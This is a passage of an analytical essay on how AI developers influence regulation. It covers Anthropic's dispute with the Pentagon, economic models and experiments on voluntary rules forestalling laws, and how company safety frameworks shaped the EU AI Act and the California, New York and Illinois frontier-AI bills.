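Anthropic told Lin's court that it had expected several hundred million dollars in recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and billions over five years. It expected that business to shrink substantially or disappear without a court order. It also reported that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled within days, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the dispute. Anthropic supplied these figures in a case where it needed to prove serious harm to win. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation and described the harm as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

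The refusal may also have brought Anthropic customers, recruits and public sympathy. The D.C. Circuit was skeptical that the label had ruined Anthropic's reputation, because the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. But demand for AI was growing quickly, so the valuation could have risen despite the dispute and is a poor measure of what Anthropic gained by refusing.

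How strongly a company's choice signals sincerity depends on what the company expected to happen when it made the choice. Hegseth had told Amodei what would happen, so Anthropic knew it was risking far more than one contract, though it may have hoped that he was bluffing or that a court would intervene. Giving in was also risky. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, testified that dropping the limits would undercut the company's "core identity", and employees who had joined because of that identity might have left. A company with such a staff could therefore have refused out of self-interest. Even so, few companies that cared only about profit would have provoked the president and risked all their federal business to restrict two uses. The refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for SB 53, which required little new work from the company.

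However, this is evidence about those two limits, and much less about Anthropic's other commitments. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Keeping the military limits risked losing one group of customers, whereas a pause would have delayed the models its whole business depends on, and a company can be willing to accept the first but not the second. Outsiders also can't infer from a company's courage in a public dispute that it will describe an awkward internal estimate candidly, which Anthropic's August risk report arguably did not do.

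The military commitment is also narrower than the publicity might suggest. Anthropic had given up its other restrictions for the Pentagon, and it opposed autonomous weapons partly because Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. It could permit them with a more reliable model without contradicting that part of its argument.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's deal. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue, or its leaders may sincerely believe that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Taking the contract was profitable and fits either explanation, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would keep a safety promise that cost it money.

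## When voluntary rules and lobbying reinforce each other: models and experiments

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted stricter limits than its customer did. More often, the public wants a company to be more careful than it is, and the company hopes that modest voluntary rules will satisfy people enough that they stop pushing for a law. Economists have modeled when this strategy should succeed, and other researchers have tested in experiments whether it does. They studied pollution, plastic waste and pesticides, not AI, so their results apply to AI developers only by analogy.

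### A model of forestalling

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model forestalling as a three-stage game. First, a group of identical companies chooses how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, both sides spend money to influence the law. Finally, the companies compete in the market, each deciding how much to produce under the pollution controls now in place.

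To enter politics, consumers have to learn how the pollution affects them, find one another and agree on what to demand. Following the economist George Stigler, Maxwell and colleagues assume that this is harder for a large public than for a few companies, and they set the companies' organizing cost to zero.

Everyone in the model looks ahead. The companies know how much each level of control would reduce their profits, and consumers know what cleaner air is worth to them after allowing for higher prices. Consumers will campaign only if they expect a law that improves on the voluntary level by enough to cover the campaign's cost. The companies can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily adopting less control than the law would require.

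Whether companies make such an offer depends on how expensive it is for consumers to organize. If organizing is very expensive, consumers stay out of politics even without an offer, so companies make none. As organizing gets cheaper, companies have to offer more to keep consumers out of politics. If it becomes very cheap, the necessary offer may cost companies more than they expect to lose in a political fight, and they fight instead. This last outcome is not certain, because a campaign also requires spending on influence, which alone can be enough to make consumers accept an offer.

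### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out market competition and the companies' own political spending. Suppose AI developers can build safeguards to a level z, which is worth 20z − z² to the public and costs the companies 5z. The public's benefit peaks at 100 when z = 10, so a campaign would demand a law at that level. The campaign costs F = 18 and succeeds with probability p = 0.5. If it fails, the companies' voluntary level, v, stays in place.

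A law would raise the public's benefit from 20v − v² to 100, which is a gain of (10 − v)². The public therefore campaigns only if

p × (10 − v)² > F.

If the companies do nothing, the public's expected gain from campaigning is 0.5 × 100 = 50. This is more than the cost of 18, so the public campaigns. If the companies raise safeguards to v = 4, the expected gain falls to 0.5 × 36 = 18, which equals the cost, and the public does not campaign. The safeguards cost the companies 20, whereas a campaign would have cost them 25 on average. The public gets 64, compared with an expected 0.5 × 100 − 18 = 32 from campaigning against companies that had done nothing.

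The companies' restraint also improves what the public would have after a failed campaign. If the public campaigned when v = 4, it would expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 64 − 18 = 64, the same as it gets by accepting 4. An offer good enough to stop a campaign must therefore leave the public better off than if the companies had done nothing and it had campaigned for 10.

Maxwell and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their full model, voluntary restraint makes consumers less eager to fight for a law and companies more eager to resist one, so any law that follows adds less restraint. But this reduction is smaller than the voluntary restraint itself, so total restraint still rises. The proof holds only if neither side's spending has too large an effect on how well the other's works.

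Changing only the cost of the campaign gives all three outcomes in the model:

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary level needed to stop it | What happens | Companies pay | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | Companies do nothing; the public campaigns | 25 on average | 42 on average |
| 18 | 4 | Companies offer 4; the public stays home | 20 | 64 |
| 60 | None | Companies do nothing; the public stays home | 0 | 0 |

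When campaigning costs 8, companies would need safeguards costing 30 to prevent a campaign, so they prefer to risk the law. The public then expects 42 instead of the 64 it would have had, even though campaigning has become cheaper. Maxwell and colleagues conclude from cases like this that governments should not automatically subsidize consumer groups. The warning applies only when organizing is already fairly cheap. Where it is so expensive that nobody campaigns, a subsidy can lead companies to show restraint they would not otherwise have offered.

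Both sides do better than they would in a political fight, but not necessarily better than they would under a well-designed law. In the example, the level that maximizes the public's benefit minus the companies' costs is 7.5, nearly twice what the companies offered. In the full model, the political fight also produces too little regulation, partly because each consumer hopes that others will pay for the campaign. Voluntary restraint can be even further from the ideal. Dana and Nadler add in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that the benefits of replacing regulation with self-regulation depend on the companies making a genuine effort.

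### Adding lobbying

Suppose the companies lobby as well as adopt safeguards, and this lowers a campaign's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.32. A voluntary level of 2.5 is now enough to stop the campaign, because 0.32 × 7.5² = 18. The companies' safeguards cost 12.5 instead of 20, so they would pay up to 7.5 for the lobbying. The public gets about 44 instead of 64.

In this example, voluntary rules and lobbying reinforce each other in the sense that together they prevent a law that neither could prevent alone. With safeguards at 2.5 and no lobbying, the public would still campaign, because its expected gain would be about 28, well above the cost of 18. With the lobbying and no safeguards, the expected gain would be 32.

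Voluntary safeguards and lobbying are also substitutes, because companies that lobby need fewer safeguards to deter a campaign. If lobbying cut a campaign's chance of success to 0.18, its expected gain would equal its cost even without any safeguards. Companies would then offer none, and the public would get nothing. A company's voluntary rules can therefore be weak because its lobbying is effective.

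Conversely, if an election raised the chance of a law to 0.72, the companies would have to offer v = 5, and would do so willingly because the safeguards would cost them 25, while a campaign would cost 36 on average. On this reasoning, the Democratic victory in the November 2026 elections should lead developers to promise more, at least until Congress acts or loses interest.

*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) models the legislature in more detail and also concludes that self-regulation and lobbying are substitutes. Legislatures often cannot agree to change an existing policy, and political scientists call the range of policies where this happens the "gridlock interval". In Baron's model, a company restrains itself just enough to enter this range, where no stricter law can pass. It lobbies to reduce the cost of its self-regulation. If activists raise the cost of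 lobbying by drawing voters' attention to the issue, the company lobbies less and restrains itself more.

Unlike the identical companies that Maxwell and colleagues assume, AI developers have different costs and different views of the danger. Because the companies in the model are identical, none can gain by burdening a rival, and none lobbies for stricter rules. But Anthropic helps to fund Public First, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, so it pays part of the campaigning cost that the model assigns to the public. This makes it harder for the other developers to forestall a law, whether Anthropic's motive is safety or an advantage over its rivals.

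### What if the companies break the promise?

In the worked example, the public did not campaign because it expected safeguards to remain at 4. If the companies later dropped them to zero, the public would have neither a law nor safeguards. Maxwell and colleagues rule this out by assuming that voluntary restraint is binding. They note that non-binding restraint would have no strategic effect. A public that expected the companies to break their promise would ignore it and campaign.

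They give examples of restraint that a company cannot easily undo. It could build cleaner technology into its factories, sell an environmental group the legal right to decide how it cuts timber, or advertise its restraint so heavily that abandoning it would ruin its image. AI safety frameworks are much easier to undo. Developers have rewritten theirs on their own authority without ruining their image.

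The public could respond to a broken promise by starting a new campaign, and fear of that might lead companies to keep their promises. This works if campaigning later is as easy and as likely to succeed as campaigning now, which it may not be. People organize more easily after an accident or during a scandal, and a company that makes a promise at such a moment can wait to break it until public attention has moved on. The forestalling model therefore supports voluntary AI rules only to the extent that something makes companies follow them. A law such as California's SB 53 partly does this, since it can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but it still lets the developer revise the framework.

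### Free riders and toxic chemicals

A company also has an incentive to leave voluntary restraint to its competitors. If they cut pollution and it does not, it saves money and still benefits from the milder law that their efforts produce. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies acting separately can still forestall regulation, because each may contribute if it knows that its refusal would start a campaign. But they can do so over a narrower range of organizing costs than companies that coordinate. The paper therefore supports letting an industry agree on voluntary limits without violating antitrust law. This is the best economic argument for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, an issue on which OpenAI has lobbied.

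Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence in the same federal inventory of toxic releases that King and Lenox later used to study Responsible Care. Releases of 17 chemicals that no regulation yet limited fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. If the threat of regulation was responsible, releases should have been lower where environmentalists were better organized. The researchers therefore compared American states by how many residents belonged to the conservation groups Sierra Club or Natural Resources Defense Council.

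States with more members did have lower releases per dollar of industrial output. An increase of about 1.4 members per thousand residents, a typical difference between states, was associated with releases lower by about 7% of the average. Because environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, Maxwell and colleagues used the part of membership they could predict from other facts, including education and voting. This solves the problem only if education and voting don't affect pollution in other ways, which is doubtful. Educated voters might attract cleaner factories, for example.

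The inventory itself may have helped. Before 1987, citizens often had no way to find out what a factory released, so publishing the figures made it easier for them to organize. Maxwell and colleagues could not test this explanation directly, because nobody had collected the data earlier. But the dirtiest states improved fastest, and every state except Montana followed the general trend. If the explanation is right, a law that only requires AI companies to disclose information could lead them to adopt stricter voluntary rules.

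### Do voluntary rules reduce support for a law?

The model assumes that people want a law less once companies have restrained themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. One group of activists was made up of 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. Another had signed an online petition on climate change.

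The experiments covered six issues: plastic packaging, genetically modified food, insecticides, wind turbines, tuna fishing and car fuel efficiency. Participants first said whether they supported a strict government rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for packaged food and drinks. They then imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step, and answered again. Malhotra and colleagues varied how much the companies did and how many of them did it. In the plastics case, either all manufacturers or half would use at least 70% recycled material (deep self-regulation) or at least 30% (shallow self-regulation).

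Modest voluntary steps made all three groups less likely to want the strict rule, especially when the whole industry took part. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations, based on these results, of many possible balances of power between supporters and opponents of regulation. Without self-regulation, supporters prevailed in 68% of cases. Deep rules adopted by the whole industry reduced this to 4%, but even shallow rules reduced it to 16%. These percentages are shares of the simulated cases, not the chances that any real bill would pass.

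If this holds for AI, it should worry anyone who wants strict regulation. Most of the largest developers have signed the same pledges, while outside assessors give their safety frameworks low scores. This is close to the arrangement that Malhotra and colleagues found most economical for companies, in which every company joins but the requirements are weak.

But the experiments have weaknesses. Participants answered the same question before and after reading about the companies, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. The proposed laws were also drastic, and someone who no longer wants to ban plastic containers may still want to tax them. It is also reasonable to stop supporting a ban if companies really have made the problem smaller.

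Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much smaller effects. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for companies' work on such issues.) They registered their plans in advance and ran two randomized experiments, both using real corporate pledges, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population.

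In their first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's efforts to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Within each group, some read that Coca-Cola supported a proposed deposit on plastic bottles, some read that it opposed the deposit, and the rest read nothing about its position. Coca-Cola had in fact taken both sides in different places, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone. Reading about the company's efforts had no significant effect on support for the deposit. It improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company's position on the deposit more persuasive.

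Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to give voluntary efforts the best chance of changing people's minds. They chose insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect, because fewer people have firm opinions about it. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit these chemicals, along with praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or 5 when the researchers compared each person's answers before and after.

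The increase was small partly because the information seemed to both raise and lower support for regulation. Participants who read about Walmart thought it less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with more support. But these participants also thought that companies were already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. An AI developer's safety framework could similarly persuade some people that a law is practical and others that it is unnecessary.

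Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effects when a whole industry acted, and Walmart is only one company, so Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide version. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points, a marginally significant result. This is good evidence that voluntary rules seldom change the general public's view of regulation by much.

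It is weaker evidence against forestalling. In the model, companies need to influence the people who decide whether to pay for a campaign, who are mostly activists and officials. Kim and colleagues did not test these groups. Malhotra and colleagues did, but no other study in this group repeated that part. A developer that wants to avoid a law may not need to change the average voter's mind if it can persuade a few advocacy groups to work on something else.

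### Does exposing a weak promise help?

If voluntary rules can weaken demand for a law, critics might hope to restore that demand by showing that the rules are empty. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this with 2,112 Swiss adults, using greenwashing, the environmental version of ethics washing. Participants read about either supermarkets' plastic packaging or car importers' greenhouse gas emissions. Some then read about the companies' voluntary efforts. Others read the same text followed by a magazine-style article that accused the companies of exaggerating. A comparison group read about a procedure in the Swiss parliament.

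The accusation lowered people's rating of how well the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the comparison group, but did not significantly change their support for strict regulation. Support for making companies report on their efforts was 0.16 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who had read only the companies' side, a weakly significant difference. Learning about the voluntary measures without the accusation had no significant effect on support for either kind of law, which agrees with Kim and colleagues.

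Kolcava suggests that many people already held firm views. Support for regulating disposable products was already high, so it had little room to rise. The accusation also made readers of the plastics version more likely to hold consumers responsible, perhaps because they felt they should make up for companies' failures. The accusation increased support for regulation mainly among people on the political right and people less concerned about the environment, who had initially supported it less.

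Reports that AI companies have broken their promises may similarly lower trust in the companies without leading to a law. Public opinion on AI might be easier to change than Swiss opinion on plastic, because the subject is newer. Kolcava concludes that organized campaigns and petitions are a better check on companies than broad shifts in opinion, and even so, this seems sensible for AI too.

### Activists and the risk of looking too good

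Activists can boycott a company instead of going through the government. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model the choices of a company, an activist group and a regulator over time. A boycott makes the company more likely to restrain itself if no regulator is active, and makes public regulation more likely if one is. Activism therefore accompanies self-regulation but tends to replace public regulation, since activists have less reason to act where the state already does.

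The later journal version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay, because everyone waits to see whether someone else will solve the problem. Delay may be especially harmful with AI, since models improve quickly and a law passed two years late may cover systems nobody uses any more. But early rules may be badly designed, so some delay could be beneficial.

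A company also has to consider what regulators will learn from its restraint. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Lyon and Maxwell (2016) argue that self-regulation may prevent a law, but if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from companies that have already shown they can do more. Maxwell explains that a company with low compliance costs can either blend in with its industry and hope for lenient treatment later, or do much more, which reduces the chance of a law but makes the company a target for strict enforcement if one passes.

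A company that expects regulation may therefore have reason to do less than it easily could, or to do it quietly, which complicates the usual suspicion that companies exaggerate their virtue. This suggests another motive for AI developers to keep their safety frameworks vague. A developer that promised to pass a specific test would be telling legislators exactly what they could require. But a developer that does very little would also be likely to write a vague framework, so the vagueness doesn't show which explanation is right.

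Regulators can reward good conduct instead of punishing it. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 program, in which more than 1,200 American companies promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals beyond what the law required. Companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with many environmentalists, as the forestalling model would predict. Innes and Sam also found that inspectors visited participating companies less often. How much AI developers disclose may depend on how regulators use the information. A developer with a good safety record would have reason to publicize it if regulators responded with fewer inspections, but to keep quiet if it expected the treatment Lyon and Maxwell describe.

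### Reputation, philanthropy and access

Timothy Werner argued in 2015 that companies with strong reputations for social responsibility gain more access to Congress. *Corporate Lobbying and ESG Reports* (Liu, Wei and Zhang, 2023) summarizes his reasoning: politicians worry about public ties to disreputable companies, so a good reputation makes a meeting less risky for them. The reputation can also help on unrelated issues. For example, a company admired for its treatment of workers may find it easier to get a meeting about taxes.

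Liu and colleagues investigated whether companies behave as if they believed this. They combined American companies' ESG reports from 1999 to 2017 with records of their lobbying and campaign contributions. In an average year, 42% of companies that lobbied issued a report, compared with 33% of those that did not. Lobbying companies also put more numbers in their reports, which might show that they could supply legislators with useful information, but the difference was tiny. Numbers made up 4.6% of an average report, and lobbying added 0.04 percentage points.

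Liu and colleagues emphasize that these are correlations. A company that has a profitable year may be able to afford both a report and a lobbyist. The link between reporting and lobbying was also no stronger when a company's political action committee gave money to candidates, although the researchers had thought it might be. The study does not show that the reports helped companies get meetings.

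Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors argued in 2020 that large American companies also use some of their charitable giving as a political tool. The companies' foundations tended to give more in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. Voters can look up a company's campaign contributions, but they have little reason to see a gift to a local hospital as political. Such gifts are also usually tax-deductible.

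A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their equity to charity, so both companies are tied to large-scale philanthropy. If this money funds research groups that advise governments on AI, it could influence policy even if no donor intends it to, because groups that depend on AI wealth may hesitate to recommend rules that would reduce that wealth.

Access through reputation is a different mechanism from forestalling, and the experiments on public opinion hardly test it. Coca-Cola's pledges did not help it persuade ordinary people, but a legislator who meets a company's experts gets much more from them than a press release. Kim and colleagues say their studies reveal little about direct lobbying of regulators. Officials also differ in how much they value a reputation for restraint. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use may have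 impressed some members of Congress, but it led the Defense Department to exclude the company.

### Conditions for reinforcement and substitution

All the models and experiments in this section come from outside AI, as do the studies of access and philanthropy. Most concern environmental policy in the United States, though Kolcava's experiment took place in Switzerland. The references to AI below extend their results to AI companies, on which nobody has tested them.

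Voluntary rules and lobbying are likely to reinforce each other when:

- **A campaign for a law is worthwhile, but only just.** A small amount of restraint and a small amount of lobbying can then stop it together, as in the worked example.
- **The whole industry joins.** Malhotra and colleagues found that weak rules discouraged demands for regulation most when every company took part, although Kim and colleagues found almost no such effect on the general public. Joint pledges by AI developers meet this condition.
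- **People believe that the restraint will last.** If they expect companies to drop it, they have no reason to give up a campaign. A company that can keep this belief alive and weaken its rules later gains the most.
- **Officials reward a good record.** They may offer access, as Werner argued, or fewer inspections, as in the 33/50 program. A developer's published safety framework may similarly earn it a part in drafting a law such as SB 53.

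They are likely to substitute for each other when:

- **Lobbying can defeat a campaign without help.** Companies then have no need for voluntary rules, and weak rules may be a sign of political strength.
- **Activists make lobbying expensive.** In Baron's model, public attention to an issue leads a company to lobby less and restrain itself more.
- **Stopping a campaign would cost more than fighting it.** When organizing is very cheap, companies may abandon voluntary restraint and put their money into opposing the law.
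- **Regulators demand more from companies that have shown they can do more.** A company may then hide how cheaply it could comply and rely on lobbying to keep the requirements low.

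## How company practice became the text of AI law

The rules that California, New York and the European Union adopted in 2025 resemble safety frameworks that companies had already written. Some laws require more than the companies had done voluntarily, and the most ambitious American bill failed. The companies' letters and the successive drafts of these laws are better evidence of influence than spending figures, because readers can compare them line by line.

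### The European AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. As Yew and Judge recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Google asked the Commission to make clear that the law did not cover open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Many smaller developers also wanted this exemption, and the final Act includes one, though not for high-risk uses. Google also wanted the law to give priority to privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' devices without gathering their data in one place. The draft required companies to give regulators direct access to their datasets, which Google argued was impossible for a company using these techniques. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for them.

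After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI had already told officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, even if customers might put it to high-risk uses, according to documents that TIME published in 2023. The European Parliament's text imposed duties on the makers of such models but did not class every model as high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The proposal suited the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied against strict rules.

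The three governments lost the main argument. Under the Act, companies with the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. But the Act left the details to a code of practice, so companies that had failed to prevent binding duties could still influence what those duties meant.

Independent experts drafted the code with comments from almost a thousand participants. Developers of large models also had their own workshops with the drafters, and in April 2025 the watchdog groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The final code, published that July, resembles the companies' own frameworks. Under it, a company describes the severe risks it will look for, sets its own risk levels, tests its models and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The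 code goes beyond earlier practice by requiring the company to justify that decision to the Commission's AI Office, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, although Google warned that it might slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

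Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the duty to report depends entirely on how "serious incident" is defined. A narrow definition would leave regulators unaware of dangers that the developer already knew about.

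### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent disasters such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. Several developers promised governments something similar at the Seoul summit, but each company set its own threshold and no court could enforce the promise.

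Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted California to concentrate on punishing companies after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand. It also asked him to drop a proposed state agency and to have courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company was liable. In August Wiener removed the agency and greatly limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. His public statement that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all, is unusually direct evidence that a developer changed a bill.

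The amended bill still required annual audits and made companies liable for disasters, although critics could say that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to weaken the strictest AI bill in the country. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. No other leading developer went that far, but Elon Musk personally supported the bill even though it would have applied to xAI.

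OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

Some opponents made an argument that did not depend on the companies' interests. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* considers a regulator whose only job is to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Interest groups and politicians would press it to deal with other problems, and its staff would have reasons to agree, so it might gradually begin regulating ordinary uses of AI. The August amendments removed the agency, which partly addressed this concern, but the prediction could still apply to later laws that create one.

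Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI's main argument against the bill was different. Prominent Democrats in Congress and some leading AI researchers had also opposed it. The companies got the result they wanted, but the public record does not show whether Newsom would have signed the bill if they had stayed silent.

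### SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, they recommended that the state protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and make developers disclose more. Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, based on these recommendations.

SB 53 applies in full to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

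Leading developers had already published frameworks and, in many cases, reports on new models. Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalize what it and others were already doing. The state went beyond existing practice mainly by requiring incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It did not specify a danger threshold or any safeguard that a model must have.

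An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030. Wiener removed that requirement in early September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have asked for the change but doesn't show it, and trade associations had been lobbying against the bill all summer.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety testing agreement with the federal government. The final law is much narrower, allowing California to accept compliance only with a comparable federal rule on reporting incidents. OpenAI welcomed this as a step toward a single national standard.

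### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with the bill's sponsors and signed it that December on the condition that the legislature adopt the changes.

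The changes removed the prohibition, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favorably of the resulting law, which takes effect in January 2027, while asking for a federal one.

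The technology industry had lobbied Hochul to weaken the bill, but she had another reason to copy California. Eight days before she signed, President Trump issued an executive order threatening states whose AI laws his administration considered burdensome, and state laws are harder to portray as a confusing patchwork when two large states have the same one. The drafts show what changed, but not how much the lobbying or the order influenced her.

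Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Earlier outside reviews, such as METR's at Anthropic, needed the company's consent. The law removes the option to refuse an audit, but it is unclear how well auditors can do the job if the company still controls most of the evidence.

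| Measure | Main duties | What leading developers already did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; justify decisions to a regulator; report incidents; use outside evaluators in many cases | Published frameworks and tested their own models | Goes beyond practice |
| California SB 1047 | Annual audits; ability to shut models down; no release at unreasonable risk | Made voluntary promises with thresholds they set themselves | Failed |
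| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Published frameworks | Mostly copies practice |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Published frameworks | Mostly copies practice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Allowed occasional outside reviews | Goes beyond practice |

### Is a company's own framework a good legal standard?

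Supporters of a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks say it allows courts to enforce promises that companies could otherwise quietly break. Critics say it lets the companies choose the standard and then puts the authority of the state behind their choice.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model to show how regulation can benefit the companies it restricts. In the model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, then one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can backfire, but under a stronger one that binds both, each company can count on the other to do its share. Both can then end up better off than without regulation, and the product becomes safer and performs better. A company in this position might sincerely want a law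 that restricts it, because its own promises could not bind the other company.

This supports the case for an enforceable minimum, which SB 53 lacks. A developer can comply by promising very little and keeping to it. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each promise is therefore enforceable only until the company publicly withdraws it. The law is still an improvement, because a company can no longer claim to follow a rule while ignoring it.

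Companies can also separate the document they must obey from the one they advertise. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A month after the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause. OpenAI also keeps its legal duties and voluntary practices in separate documents. The promises California can enforce may therefore be weaker than the ones that earned these companies their reputations.

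The penalties are small as well. A violation of SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the full law covers. If a developer could earn an extra $100 million by launching a model early and skipping a test it had promised to run, a single maximum fine would take only 1% of the gain, even if the state were certain to find out. The state might treat this as several violations, and publicity could cost the company much more than the fine. In Europe, by contrast, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

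The EU AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, so a regulator can object that a company's framework is not good enough. In California, the state mainly has to determine whether the company followed the framework it wrote. This is easier for a court to judge and requires less technical knowledge from officials, but compliance matters less if the framework is flawed.

### When safety work becomes an argument against regulation

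Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can be a form of political influence. They borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003 when writing about file-sharing software. A company can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it, for example by redesigning a product so that the law no longer applies, or by changing the law, usually through lobbying.

Their example of avoidance is a 2018 agreement in which Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption prevented either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. If the law accepts this, many privacy rules no longer apply, yet Google still learns how well its advertisements work.

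Yew and Judge's account of changing the law is more relevant to frontier models. Safety frameworks depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Companies make voluntary frameworks look reliable by describing these tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous. But they also call the science of evaluation young, which makes a detailed law look premature. Governments and universities then fund research to improve the tests, and their involvement makes the voluntary system more credible. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire cannot cross it.

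In 2023, OpenAI argued that the science of risk evaluation was immature when it urged governments to help develop it. Amodei made the same argument in his letter on SB 1047, where he wrote that the young science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." But he also cautiously endorsed the amended bill in that letter, so he was arguing for a more flexible law rather than against having one.

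Yew and Judge write that a technique may provide significant protection even when the company's description of it distracts from its effect on regulation. Encryption, for example, stops thieves from reading messages. An evaluation that reveals a model's ability to help build a weapon is valuable even if the company also cites it when lobbying a senator. The science of evaluation may be as young as the companies say, since METR, which does not sell models, has also found some of their evidence weak.

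The two claims conflict, however. If the tests are too unreliable for a law to require, they are also a poor reason to trust a company's decision that a model is safe to release. A developer can reconcile the claims only by arguing that it can revise its tests faster than a legislature can revise a statute. That argument is plausible, and it supports a law that sets the goal and lets a regulator update the tests, much as Europe has tried to do.

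### The campaign for federal preemption

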